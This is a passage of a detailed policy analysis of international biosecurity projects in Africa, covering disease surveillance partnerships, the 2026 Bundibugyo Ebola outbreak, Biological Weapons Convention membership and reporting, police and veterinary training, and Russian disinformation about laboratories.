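Sources differ on whether Germany has also funded the project. The Global Partnership's *Background*, its history of SIMBA, describes the project as "supported by Canada and Germany". But the Robert Koch Institute, which did the German work, named only Canada as the funder in *"Health Security Partnership in Africa" advocates for better surveillance* (2024). The 2025 release credits Canada "from the start" and adds only Britain, and the Global Partnership's project list names Canada and Britain as the responsible members and the institute as a collaborating partner. Germany therefore almost certainly implemented the project without funding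 it, although the institute may have contributed staff time that Canada did not cover.

The confusion is understandable because Germany was paying for similar work in some of the same countries. Its foreign ministry launched the German Biosecurity Programme in 2013, with the Robert Koch Institute as one of its partners. According to the Global Partnership's *Previous Projects*, the programme's 2023–2025 phase covered Mali, Morocco and Tunisia.

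### From a rumour to a response

The partnership supports three methods of surveillance, which find different things.

In indicator-based surveillance, clinics routinely report how many patients each week fit the definition of each listed disease, and a district office compares the numbers with what is normal for the season. If a district that usually has two cases of meningitis a week has twelve, someone investigates. The counts work well for following familiar diseases but poorly for detecting unfamiliar ones, which are not listed on the form. They also leave out patients who never reach a clinic.

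Event-based surveillance fills some of these gaps by starting from unconfirmed reports. A typical case would go like this:

1. A village health worker, a radio station or a post online reports several unexplained deaths. This is the signal.
2. Surveillance staff discard duplicates and reports that have nothing to do with disease.
3. They check the rest by phoning the nearest clinic or sending someone to look. A signal that proves true becomes an event.
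4. They judge how serious it is, from the number of people ill, how they became ill and whether the disease could cross a border.
5. A team isolates patients, traces their contacts and takes samples, and the government warns its neighbours and WHO.

The laboratory then tries to identify the organism. Genomic surveillance adds detail by reading its genetic material. A sequencing machine produces many short fragments, and software removes the unreliable ones, orders the rest and compares the result with known genomes. This can show which variant is spreading, whether a drug is likely to work and whether two clusters of cases are connected. If investigators suspect an attack, an unusual genome can also be a clue to where the organism came from. Sequencing rarely provides the first warning, though, because someone must already have taken a sample.

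Delays often build up between these steps. Routine counts may sit in one office, rumours in another and animal disease data in a different ministry. Wilton Park reported that, at the time of the 2022 meeting on SIMBA, Africa CDC ran event-based surveillance for the continent while WHO coordinated indicator-based surveillance. Only seven African countries had shown that they could combine human, animal and environmental data. Africa CDC's system did not record plant diseases, although attacks on crops are among the threats that concern SIMBA.

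Participants at that meeting also suggested using artificial intelligence to produce maps and calendars of biological risk and to find weak points in existing operations, so that money would go where it was most useful. There is little public evidence of progress on this so far. The Global Partnership's April 2026 update mentions AI biosecurity pilots that CEPI and Africa CDC planned for that year, but doesn't describe them. In March 2026, CEPI and WHO's Africa office brought nearly 70 experts to Nairobi to discuss AI tools for pandemic preparedness and vaccine research, and the experts were still working out what the first use should be. Such tools depend on the reports they receive, so they would be least reliable where nobody is reporting.

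### What the partnership has delivered

Phase one mostly produced plans. The Robert Koch Institute described it as a 14-month project, and in spring 2024 its staff were still working mainly on roadmaps. Shared dashboards and laboratory training were to follow. Africa CDC drew up guidelines on high-consequence agents and toxins (the organisms and poisons that could do the most harm). The six countries reported on their progress at a meeting that spring, but the partners' account of it, allAfrica's *Joint Press Release On Strengthening Surveillance in Africa*, contains no figures. The partners later claimed "tangible gains", but Global Affairs Canada's public record of both agreements, *A Health-Security Partnership to Strengthen Disease Surveillance and Epidemic Intelligence in Africa*, lists the results achieved as "N/A", even though the project has closed.

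The Robert Koch Institute and South African health bodies ran a five-day course in Johannesburg in March 2026, based on the roadmap that South Africa had agreed in phase one. It covered early detection and coordinated response and ended with a tabletop exercise. A similar course ran in Tunis from 18 to 22 May. On the last day, participants tried out WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a system that searches public sources for signs of outbreaks, and discussed how Tunisia could combine its routine counts with its event reports. The updates do not include the number of people trained on either course.

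The sequencing work is better documented. The Global Partnership reports that in May 2026 the Robert Koch Institute installed a powerful workstation and secure data storage at Morocco's Institut National d'Hygiène in Rabat, and gave a high-performance laptop to the Institut Pasteur du Maroc. It also upgraded a system that an earlier collaboration had left at the Charles Nicolle hospital in Tunis. The Rabat and Tunis laboratories can now analyse sequences on site. Eight people in Rabat learned to check and compare the genomes of viruses such as influenza, and five in Tunis learned to assemble bacterial genomes and look for antibiotic resistance genes.

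Training only thirteen people may be enough, since a national laboratory may need only a few people who can do this work, and the institute left its software and teaching materials online for them. But laboratories could lose these skills when staff leave. If two or three of the five people in Tunis change jobs, the upgraded computer there may get little use.

All seven countries sent representatives to a 45-person progress review in Johannesburg on 28–29 April 2026. They visited South Africa's Emergency Operations Centre, where equipment the partnership paid for runs live surveillance dashboards. *Partners Review Progress on Strengthening Disease Surveillance and Health Security Across Africa* (Rwenji, 2026) lists the improvements that countries reported: wider use of integrated surveillance, stronger event reporting, more sequencing and safer laboratory practice. The list has no numbers,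 and the countries were describing their own performance to their funders and advisers.

For the first time, the programme also held a dialogue on surveillance between health officials and military and security representatives. Military speakers from The Gambia and Namibia described how their institutions help with outbreak detection and border surveillance. South Africa presented how its health department, police and military health service work together, and the organisers recommended this cooperation as a model. Participants agreed that many countries still lack such structured coordination, which was one of the project's purposes when it began three years earlier.

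The most useful result would be a change in the time it takes to detect an outbreak. In principle, a country can measure this simply by recording when the first patient in each outbreak fell ill, when somebody recognised the problem and when the authorities heard about it, then comparing the intervals between these dates before and after the project. None of the partners' announcements, training reports or meeting accounts includes such a comparison. It is reasonable to ask for one because Canada expected phase one, among other results, to improve the rapid detection of outbreaks.

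Even a measured improvement would be hard to credit to this project alone. Besides the German programme, Britain's health security agency had its own surveillance partnership with Morocco. In West Africa, which includes The Gambia and Mali, the Global Fund has spent three years helping to extend a Senegalese early warning system based on patients' symptoms. A useful evaluation would have to follow particular outbreaks and find out which training, equipment or contact helped to detect them.

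### How small the project is

Phase one's C$5 million was worth about US$3.7 million at US$0.74 to the Canadian dollar, roughly the average rate for 2023. The 2022 estimate for a continental surveillance network was US$3 billion to set up and US$700 million a year to run. Phase one's funding equals about one eight-hundredth of the set-up cost, or about two days of running costs.

These sums cover different things. The estimate includes building laboratories and training skilled staff across Africa, whereas phase one paid for advice, planning and training in six countries that already had laboratories and surveillance staff. The phase one figure also excludes phase two and whatever the governments themselves spent. As a crude correction, if the set-up cost were split equally among the African Union's 55 members, six countries would need about US$330 million, almost 90 times what Canada provided.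 Wilton Park's report attributes the estimate only to "one analysis", so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. It seems clear, though, that a project of this size can improve existing systems but can't pay for missing ones.

### The dispute over security aims

Canada funds the partnership through its Weapons Threat Reduction Program and classifies all of the phase one money as aid for "security system management and reform", none as health. The health ministries involved get disease surveillance either way, but people have long disagreed about whether health work should depend on security money and security arguments.

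Critics worry that this approach shifts priorities towards what donors fear. A rich country has most reason to fear a disease that could reach its own population or serve as a weapon, while an African health ministry may be more concerned with malaria and tuberculosis. Some of Canada's language supports this criticism. Global Affairs Canada describes its 2025 grant for Africa CDC's laboratory programme, a separate project, as a response to threats of "deliberate disease" that are "emanating from Africa". This presents the continent as a source of danger, although Africans would probably be the first victims of an attack there.

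The other common objection is to the involvement of armies. Sick people may avoid health workers they associate with soldiers, which would slow detection, and patient information could end up with the security services. This is a serious concern in countries like Mali, where soldiers seized power in 2020. Participants at the Johannesburg review seem to have recognised part of the problem, because they asked for rules on sharing data securely and for transparent governance, as well as closer coordination.

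Supporters reply that security budgets bring money that health budgets lack. Canada's weapons programme has paid for a hospital in Tunis to study resistant bacteria, which it would not normally do. Armies and border agencies can also provide transport and work in places that civilian health staff struggle to reach. DGAP (2025), a foreign policy institute in Berlin, argues more broadly that governments that ignore the links between health, security and economic stability will be less resilient in the long term. Ben Marc Diendéré, Canada's observer at the African Union, justified the project in 2024 by saying that biological threats were rising, including the deliberate use of disease by states or terrorists.

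The training so far gives little sign of distorted priorities. It has covered influenza, the COVID-19 virus and resistant hospital bacteria, everyday public health problems that a donor interested only in bioterrorism would be unlikely to choose. The lists of high-consequence agents that countries are now drawing up deserve closer attention, because a listed organism may attract money that a more common cause of death does not. The military side is still only under discussion, so it is too early to judge.

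Both sides would benefit from knowing how likely a deliberate attack is. Participants at the 2022 meeting called for the Global Partnership to help Africa CDC make a baseline assessment of this risk before requesting further technical and financial support to deal with it. They also proposed mapping the sites that handle dangerous organisms, together with nearby conflict and terrorist activity. It is unclear whether anyone has made the assessment. SIMBA's project list and 2026 updates contain no sign of one, and phase two began without any public reference to it.

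The closest known work to a baseline assessment of the threat is a C$7.5 million Canadian grant to WHO, running from March 2023 to October 2026. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Prevention and Mitigation of Deliberate Biological and Chemical Threats*, it pays for regional risk assessments that identify gaps in countries' ability to respond. But the grant covers chemical as well as biological threats and isn't specific to Africa, and gaps in a country's ability to respond don't show how likely an attack is. Without a baseline, neither supporters nor critics of the security spending can show whether it is in proportion to the threat.

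### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

In 2026, Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An article in SIMBA's July updates acknowledged that, as in West Africa in 2014, the authorities did not recognise the outbreak early enough to contain it immediately, but praised their work after they had confirmed the first cases. The article doesn't say when the first person fell ill or when the authorities recognised the outbreak, so it doesn't show how long the delay was.

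| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 1,460 | 452 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The July figures come from the SIMBA article, which cites WHO, and the later ones come from two editions of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By December the disease had reached eight Congolese provinces. Uganda and South Sudan also had cases, and there were patients in Germany and France by early July. In its August notice, WHO warned that delays in recognising cases make further spread more likely in households, communities and clinics.

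The Health Security Partnership is supposed to prevent this kind of failure, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan are not among its seven countries, so the outbreak doesn't show that its methods fail. Rwanda, which borders the affected east of Congo, is a fairer test, and it would be worth publishing how quickly it recognised any imported case.

The outbreak raises the question of why SIMBA's main surveillance project left Congo out in 2023 and again in 2025, since SIMBA's own history cites the Congolese Ebola epidemic of 2018–20 as a reason for creating the initiative. The partners did not explain in their announcements how they chose the members. They may have had good reasons, such as the fighting in eastern Congo or the presence of other donors. Projects on SIMBA's lists did reach Congolese specialists in early 2026, including CEPI's course in Kinshasa and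 an EU workshop on assessing biological risks, but these covered laboratory security and planning rather than finding patients.

Better surveillance might not have been enough. In the eight weeks before WHO's December notice, health workers followed up 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%. WHO blames insecurity, too little transport for supervisors, poor mobile coverage, displacement and fear in the affected communities. Courses and sequencing computers do little to solve most of these problems. Recognizing an outbreak early matters partly because the response team then has fewer contacts to find under these conditions.

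Canada responded in May 2026 with C$8 million, including C$3.5 million for WHO and C$2 million for Africa CDC to speed up surveillance and support biosecurity. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada to provide funding to help stop spread of Ebola disease* (2026) describes SIMBA as the basis of Canada's long-standing work with Africa CDC on such threats. The emergency contribution was about 60% larger than Canada's entire budget for the first phase of the surveillance partnership.

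## Preventing deliberate misuse: the weapons treaty, police work and disinformation

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Each member country has to enforce the ban at home, through its own laws, police and laboratories, and other countries mostly judge its conduct from what it chooses to report. SIMBA's fourth pillar, non-proliferation, is meant to make this arrangement work better in Africa.

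The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) has run the main treaty project since 2022. Canada, Britain, the United States and Italy pay for it, and the Government of Canada puts the Canadian share at C$3 million. According to UNODA's *Global Partnership Support*, several African parties had asked for help in carrying out the treaty. SIMBA gave the treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, a chance to raise money for several years of work. The project has four tasks:

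- persuading the remaining African states to join;
- helping parties write laws that put the treaty into effect;
- helping them prepare confidence-building measures, the yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and laws;
- getting each party to name a national contact point, an official or office that coordinates the ministries involved and deals with other countries.

Most of the work consists of meetings. The Global Partnership's *The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs continues to strengthen the universalization* describes seven events in four months. UNODA introduced officials in The Gambia and Namibia to the treaty, discussed legislation in Ethiopia and Kenya, went through draft laws in Ghana and taught officials in Togo how to fill in the yearly reports. It also brought together 65 delegates from 14 West African states.

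### African membership since 2022

Wilton Park recorded the position in November 2022, early in the project. The later membership figures below combine a 2024 UN list with *Opening Remarks African Conference on the Biological Weapons Convention*, a speech by the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2025).

| | November 2022 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| African parties | 47 | 49 |
| Signed but not ratified | Egypt, Somalia | Egypt, Somalia |
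| Neither signed nor joined | Chad, Comoros, Djibouti, Eritrea, South Sudan | Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea |
| Parties with a contact point | 29 | "considerable increase", no total |
| Parties that had ever submitted a yearly report | 22 | some first reports, no total |

Membership has probably not changed since. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) gave the worldwide total as 189 on 1 November 2026, the same as Nakamitsu's figure a year earlier.

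The two new African parties are South Sudan and the Comoros. South Sudan no longer appears among the countries outside the treaty in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Report on universalization activities* (2024). It must have joined by the end of 2023, because only Micronesia and Tuvalu joined during the period the report covers. The project was already running by then, but timing alone is weak evidence that it led South Sudan to join.

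The Comoros case is better documented. After a high-level parliamentary visit in March 2023, Comorian representatives attended a UN workshop that June whose title closely matches the project's. The National Assembly authorised the president to join the treaty in July 2024, and the country became a party on 14 February 2025. But *Comoros and Kiribati* (2025), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), credits an EU-funded project with supporting the accession, and the United States told the UN that it had also held talks with the Comoros in 2024. SIMBA's project probably helped, alongside at least two other efforts aimed at the same government.

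Of the five states still outside the treaty, Chad was the closest to joining in late 2024. A Chadian delegation had attended a regional workshop, senior foreign ministry officials had visited Geneva, and UNODA had held an event in N'Djamena for the people involved in the decision. The Implementation Support Unit put Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia in a group that wanted more information or help, or had other priorities. It expected no early action from Egypt, which has long linked its position on arms control treaties to Israel's nuclear weapons. Workshops can reassure governments worried about fees and paperwork, which participants at the 2022 meeting mentioned among the obstacles, but they are unlikely to change Egypt's position.

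### Yearly reports, contact points and laws

Parties to the treaty created confidence-building measures in 1986 to reduce suspicions about one another's biological work. Each year, a government fills in six forms covering the previous calendar year by 15 April. It can publish the report or restrict it to other parties, and in 2025 about 65% of reports were restricted.

The unit's chief gave these figures to a treaty working group in August 2025 and warned that the reports cannot show whether a country is complying (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), automatic transcript). Each government writes its own report, so a country with a secret programme could leave it out. The reports are more useful for spotting changes or finding which countries need help.

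Reporting has improved worldwide. Parties submitted a record 113 reports in 2024, and the number of parties that had never submitted one fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by August 2025. The unit held 55 training events on reporting starting in 2022, so its help may well explain part of the improvement. The presentation did not break these totals down by continent, so it is hard to tell how many of the 25 African parties that had never reported as of November 2022 have since done so.

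A survey of about 60 national contact points at a workshop in Geneva in late 2024 suggests that few of them use the reports. Some 29% never looked at other countries' reports and 30% hardly ever did, while only 7% read them regularly. Nearly half needed guidance or significant help to prepare their own. Officials also told the unit that they often had no legal authority to demand information from other ministries or laboratories. Naming a contact point therefore achieves little without a law, or at least an instruction from the top of government, to help that person get the forms filled in.

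The laws are also the hardest part of the project to measure. The treaty requires more than Africa CDC's model law on biosafety and biosecurity. A state must prohibit anyone on its territory from working on biological weapons and control exports that could contribute to such work. In Nairobi, Nakamitsu said more African states were preparing legislation, but did not say how many had passed any.

### The Nairobi conference and a new grant

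UNODA and Kenya held the first African conference on the treaty in Nairobi from 26 to 28 November 2025. UNODA's *African Conference on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2025) shows that the organisers also invited states outside the treaty, hoping they would see the benefits of joining. Kenya News Agency's *Kenya hosts inaugural African convention on biological weapons* put attendance at 49 countries. The treaty also has 49 African parties, so the agency may have reported membership instead of attendance.

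In a non-binding text, the *Declaration by the representatives of African States Parties* (2025), the participants thanked SIMBA, welcomed the new contact points and praised the countries that had recently submitted a first report. They also supported work towards legally binding verification and insisted on fair access to biological equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, neither of which SIMBA provides. Article X of the treaty promises this access, and many developing countries see it as what they get in return for joining it.

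The declaration then went to the annual meeting of all parties in Geneva in December, which never discussed matters of substance. CBW Events (2025), a reporting service that follows the treaty talks, attributes this to Russian objections about how observers may take part, which have limited every annual meeting since 2022 to procedural matters. It also reports that South Africa, speaking for the African parties, warned that the lack of substantive discussion could weaken confidence in the treaty.

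The United States, which helps pay for SIMBA's treaty project, is, like Russia, an obstacle to what the African parties want. By August 2026, negotiators in a separate working group had provisionally agreed about 90% of a report on strengthening the treaty. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. The group's last session begins on 7 December 2026.

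Canada has already funded a successor to the UN project. Global Affairs Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa* records a grant of C$4.5 million to UNODA from March 2026 to March 2029, for much the same four tasks. The grant also covers Southeast Asia and the Pacific. If Canada's earlier C$3 million was spread over four years, Africa would need half of the new grant to receive the same amount each year. The expected results include "increased accession" in Africa, but no target number of countries.

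### Fellowships and response units

Some SIMBA projects offer African scientists part of the help that states promised in Article X. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, an intergovernmental research organisation, runs them with Italian and Norwegian money. Italy pays for fellowships at the centre's laboratories in Italy, India and Cape Town, and for grants to equip laboratories in the scientists' own countries. The Norwegian project, which the centre runs with the treaty secretariat, combines fellowships with short courses in detecting dangerous organisms. The Global Partnership states no budget for either project.

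Britain also supported courses in Cape Town in December 2025 and Trieste in February 2026. Participants came from more than 30 countries across Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, so only part of this work belongs to an African initiative.

The centre is also setting up Bio-Threat Response Units inside existing laboratories. Zimbabwe and Kenya received Italian-funded grants for this in 2025, according to the Global Partnership. The units relate to Article VII, under which parties promise to help a country endangered by a violation of the treaty. A country with its own unit could begin testing samples while it waited for that help. The Partnership did not report in its April 2026 update how many people work in the units or whether they have started operating.

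### Training police and vets to work together

When a disease outbreak may be a crime, doctors and vets want to treat patients, cull animals and disinfect the site as soon as possible, while police want to preserve evidence and question witnesses. If the two groups have never met, the police may walk into a contaminated building without protection, or the health team may destroy evidence that a court would need.

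INTERPOL began a five-year programme on this problem in 2023, with money from Canada, Britain, the United States and France. Its purpose is to help police and other agencies prevent, prepare for and respond to biological incidents. Ten countries take part, three of them in Africa:

- **Tunisia.** In December 2025, INTERPOL trained instructors to teach front-line staff the signs of a suspicious incident. They came from the forensic police, national guard, customs, civil protection and laboratories for human, animal and plant health.
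- **Nigeria.** Earlier courses covered bioterrorism risks, contaminated crime scenes, and investigations that police and epidemiologists carry out together. A workshop in Abuja in March 2026 dealt with biological threats linked to foreign terrorist fighters.
- **Morocco.** A course in April 2026 prepared instructors to teach safe work at contaminated crime scenes. INTERPOL planned a simulation exercise there for September.

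INTERPOL says it uses intelligence to identify threats and guide its choice of countries. That may partly substitute for the missing baseline assessment of deliberate risk, but the Partnership has published none of the reasoning. Tunisia and Nigeria had reached the evaluation stage by April 2026. A good evaluation would test whether the new instructors have taught others, and whether police and health workers call each other sooner in a surprise exercise than before.

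The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) does the same work for livestock. Canada is giving WOAH C$10 million, more than three times its contribution to the first UN treaty project. Part of this pays for WOAH's own emergency management system and international guidance, so the African countries will not receive the full amount.

Nine countries take part: Algeria, the Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Madagascar, Malawi, Morocco, Namibia, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. In November 2025, 54 of their vets and police officers met in Harare to try out a joint WOAH and INTERPOL guide on "agro-crime", which covers nine types of offence, including terrorism against farming. Each country drafted a plan for its veterinary service and police to work together. In April 2026 they met again in Dar es Salaam to practise investigating suspicious outbreaks, including keeping a reliable record of who has handled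 each piece of evidence.

Kenya held a tabletop exercise in Mombasa from 5 to 7 May 2026 to test how it would respond to a deliberate release of highly pathogenic bird flu. Vets, health officials, laboratory staff, security agencies and county governments talked through the decisions they would make. They found gaps in surveillance, laboratory diagnosis, emergency coordination, biosecurity and communication with the public.

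The Global Partnership names these areas without describing what went wrong in each. Leaving out the details is reasonable because a public list of weak points could help an attacker. But Kenya could repeat the exercise after a year or two and publish how many of the recommendations it had carried out, which would reveal very little to an attacker.

### Russian claims about African laboratories

The same laboratories and partnerships face Russian allegations that Western governments use them for secret biological work. In July 2026, almost four years after the Berlin declaration condemned such claims, the Partnership published a summary of research by its own Counter Disinformation Initiative. The Initiative reviewed more than 200 news reports, broadcasts and social media sources about eight countries: the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Libya, Mali, Mauritania, Nigeria and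 South Africa.

The researchers found a few recurring stories, adapted to each country. The most common were claims that the West runs biological laboratories in Africa, or that foreign partners undermine national sovereignty through covert biological activity. Nigeria was the main target, with claims that it was the new home of American or Ukrainian weapons programmes and that outbreaks there, including mpox, were invented. Many claims were also about Kenya and South Africa. The researchers traced many of the stories to Russian-language state and proxy sources, from which they spread to English and French media.

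They found fewer claims in countries where Russian soldiers or mercenaries are already established, such as Mali and Libya. They argue that Russia spreads these claims to gain influence, so it needs them less where it already has it.

This explanation is plausible, but eight countries are too few to establish it. Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa also have some of the largest English-language media in Africa and many internationally funded laboratories, so they would probably produce more stories about laboratories whatever Russia's strategy was. An outside team could test the explanation by sampling each country's media the same way and adjusting for their size. The Partnership's summary also has no survey evidence on whether people believed the claims.

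The Partnership is an interested party too, because its members fund the kind of laboratories that Russia makes allegations about. Global Affairs Canada's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction-related Disinformation* records C$5 million for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security from January 2026 to March 2028. The money funds the second phase of a project against weapons disinformation that Canada leads on the Partnership's behalf. This is almost certainly the same initiative. The grant description already calls Russia's allegations false and "relentless", so the funder had reached its conclusion before this phase began.

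Russia makes the allegations officially. In 2022 it lodged a complaint under the treaty about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and asked the UN Security Council to investigate. UN officials told the council they knew of no biological weapons programme there but had no mandate or capacity to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three members voted against and ten abstained, including Gabon, Ghana and Kenya. In 2024 Russia's defence ministry alleged that the United States was moving unfinished work from Ukraine to Africa.

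According to the public record, SIMBA's projects involve safety courses, diagnostic equipment and disease surveillance, and nothing that resembles weapons work. But some facts about the projects are easy to misuse. Finland's military medicine centre equips laboratories in Tanzania, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency pays for police training, and Canada funds disease surveillance from a weapons programme. If a government hides such links and a journalist finds them, an innocent project looks suspicious.

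Host countries can use confidence-building measures to disclose the links first. The form on laboratories covers who finances the work, including any defence ministry. If Nigeria, for example, reported a laboratory's funders, location and research every year, its neighbours could compare an allegation with a record that predates it. This works only if countries submit the reports and make them public, because a citizen who reads a rumour online cannot consult a restricted file. SIMBA's project list could serve the same purpose if it were complete and included funding amounts.

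At the August 2026 talks, Russia pressed for consideration of its proposal that the yearly reports cover overseas military laboratories. Western governments may suspect that the proposal is propaganda, since a new form on such laboratories could seem to confirm that they are a problem. African governments don't have to wait for agreement on it, because they can already use the existing forms to declare who pays for the laboratories on their territory.
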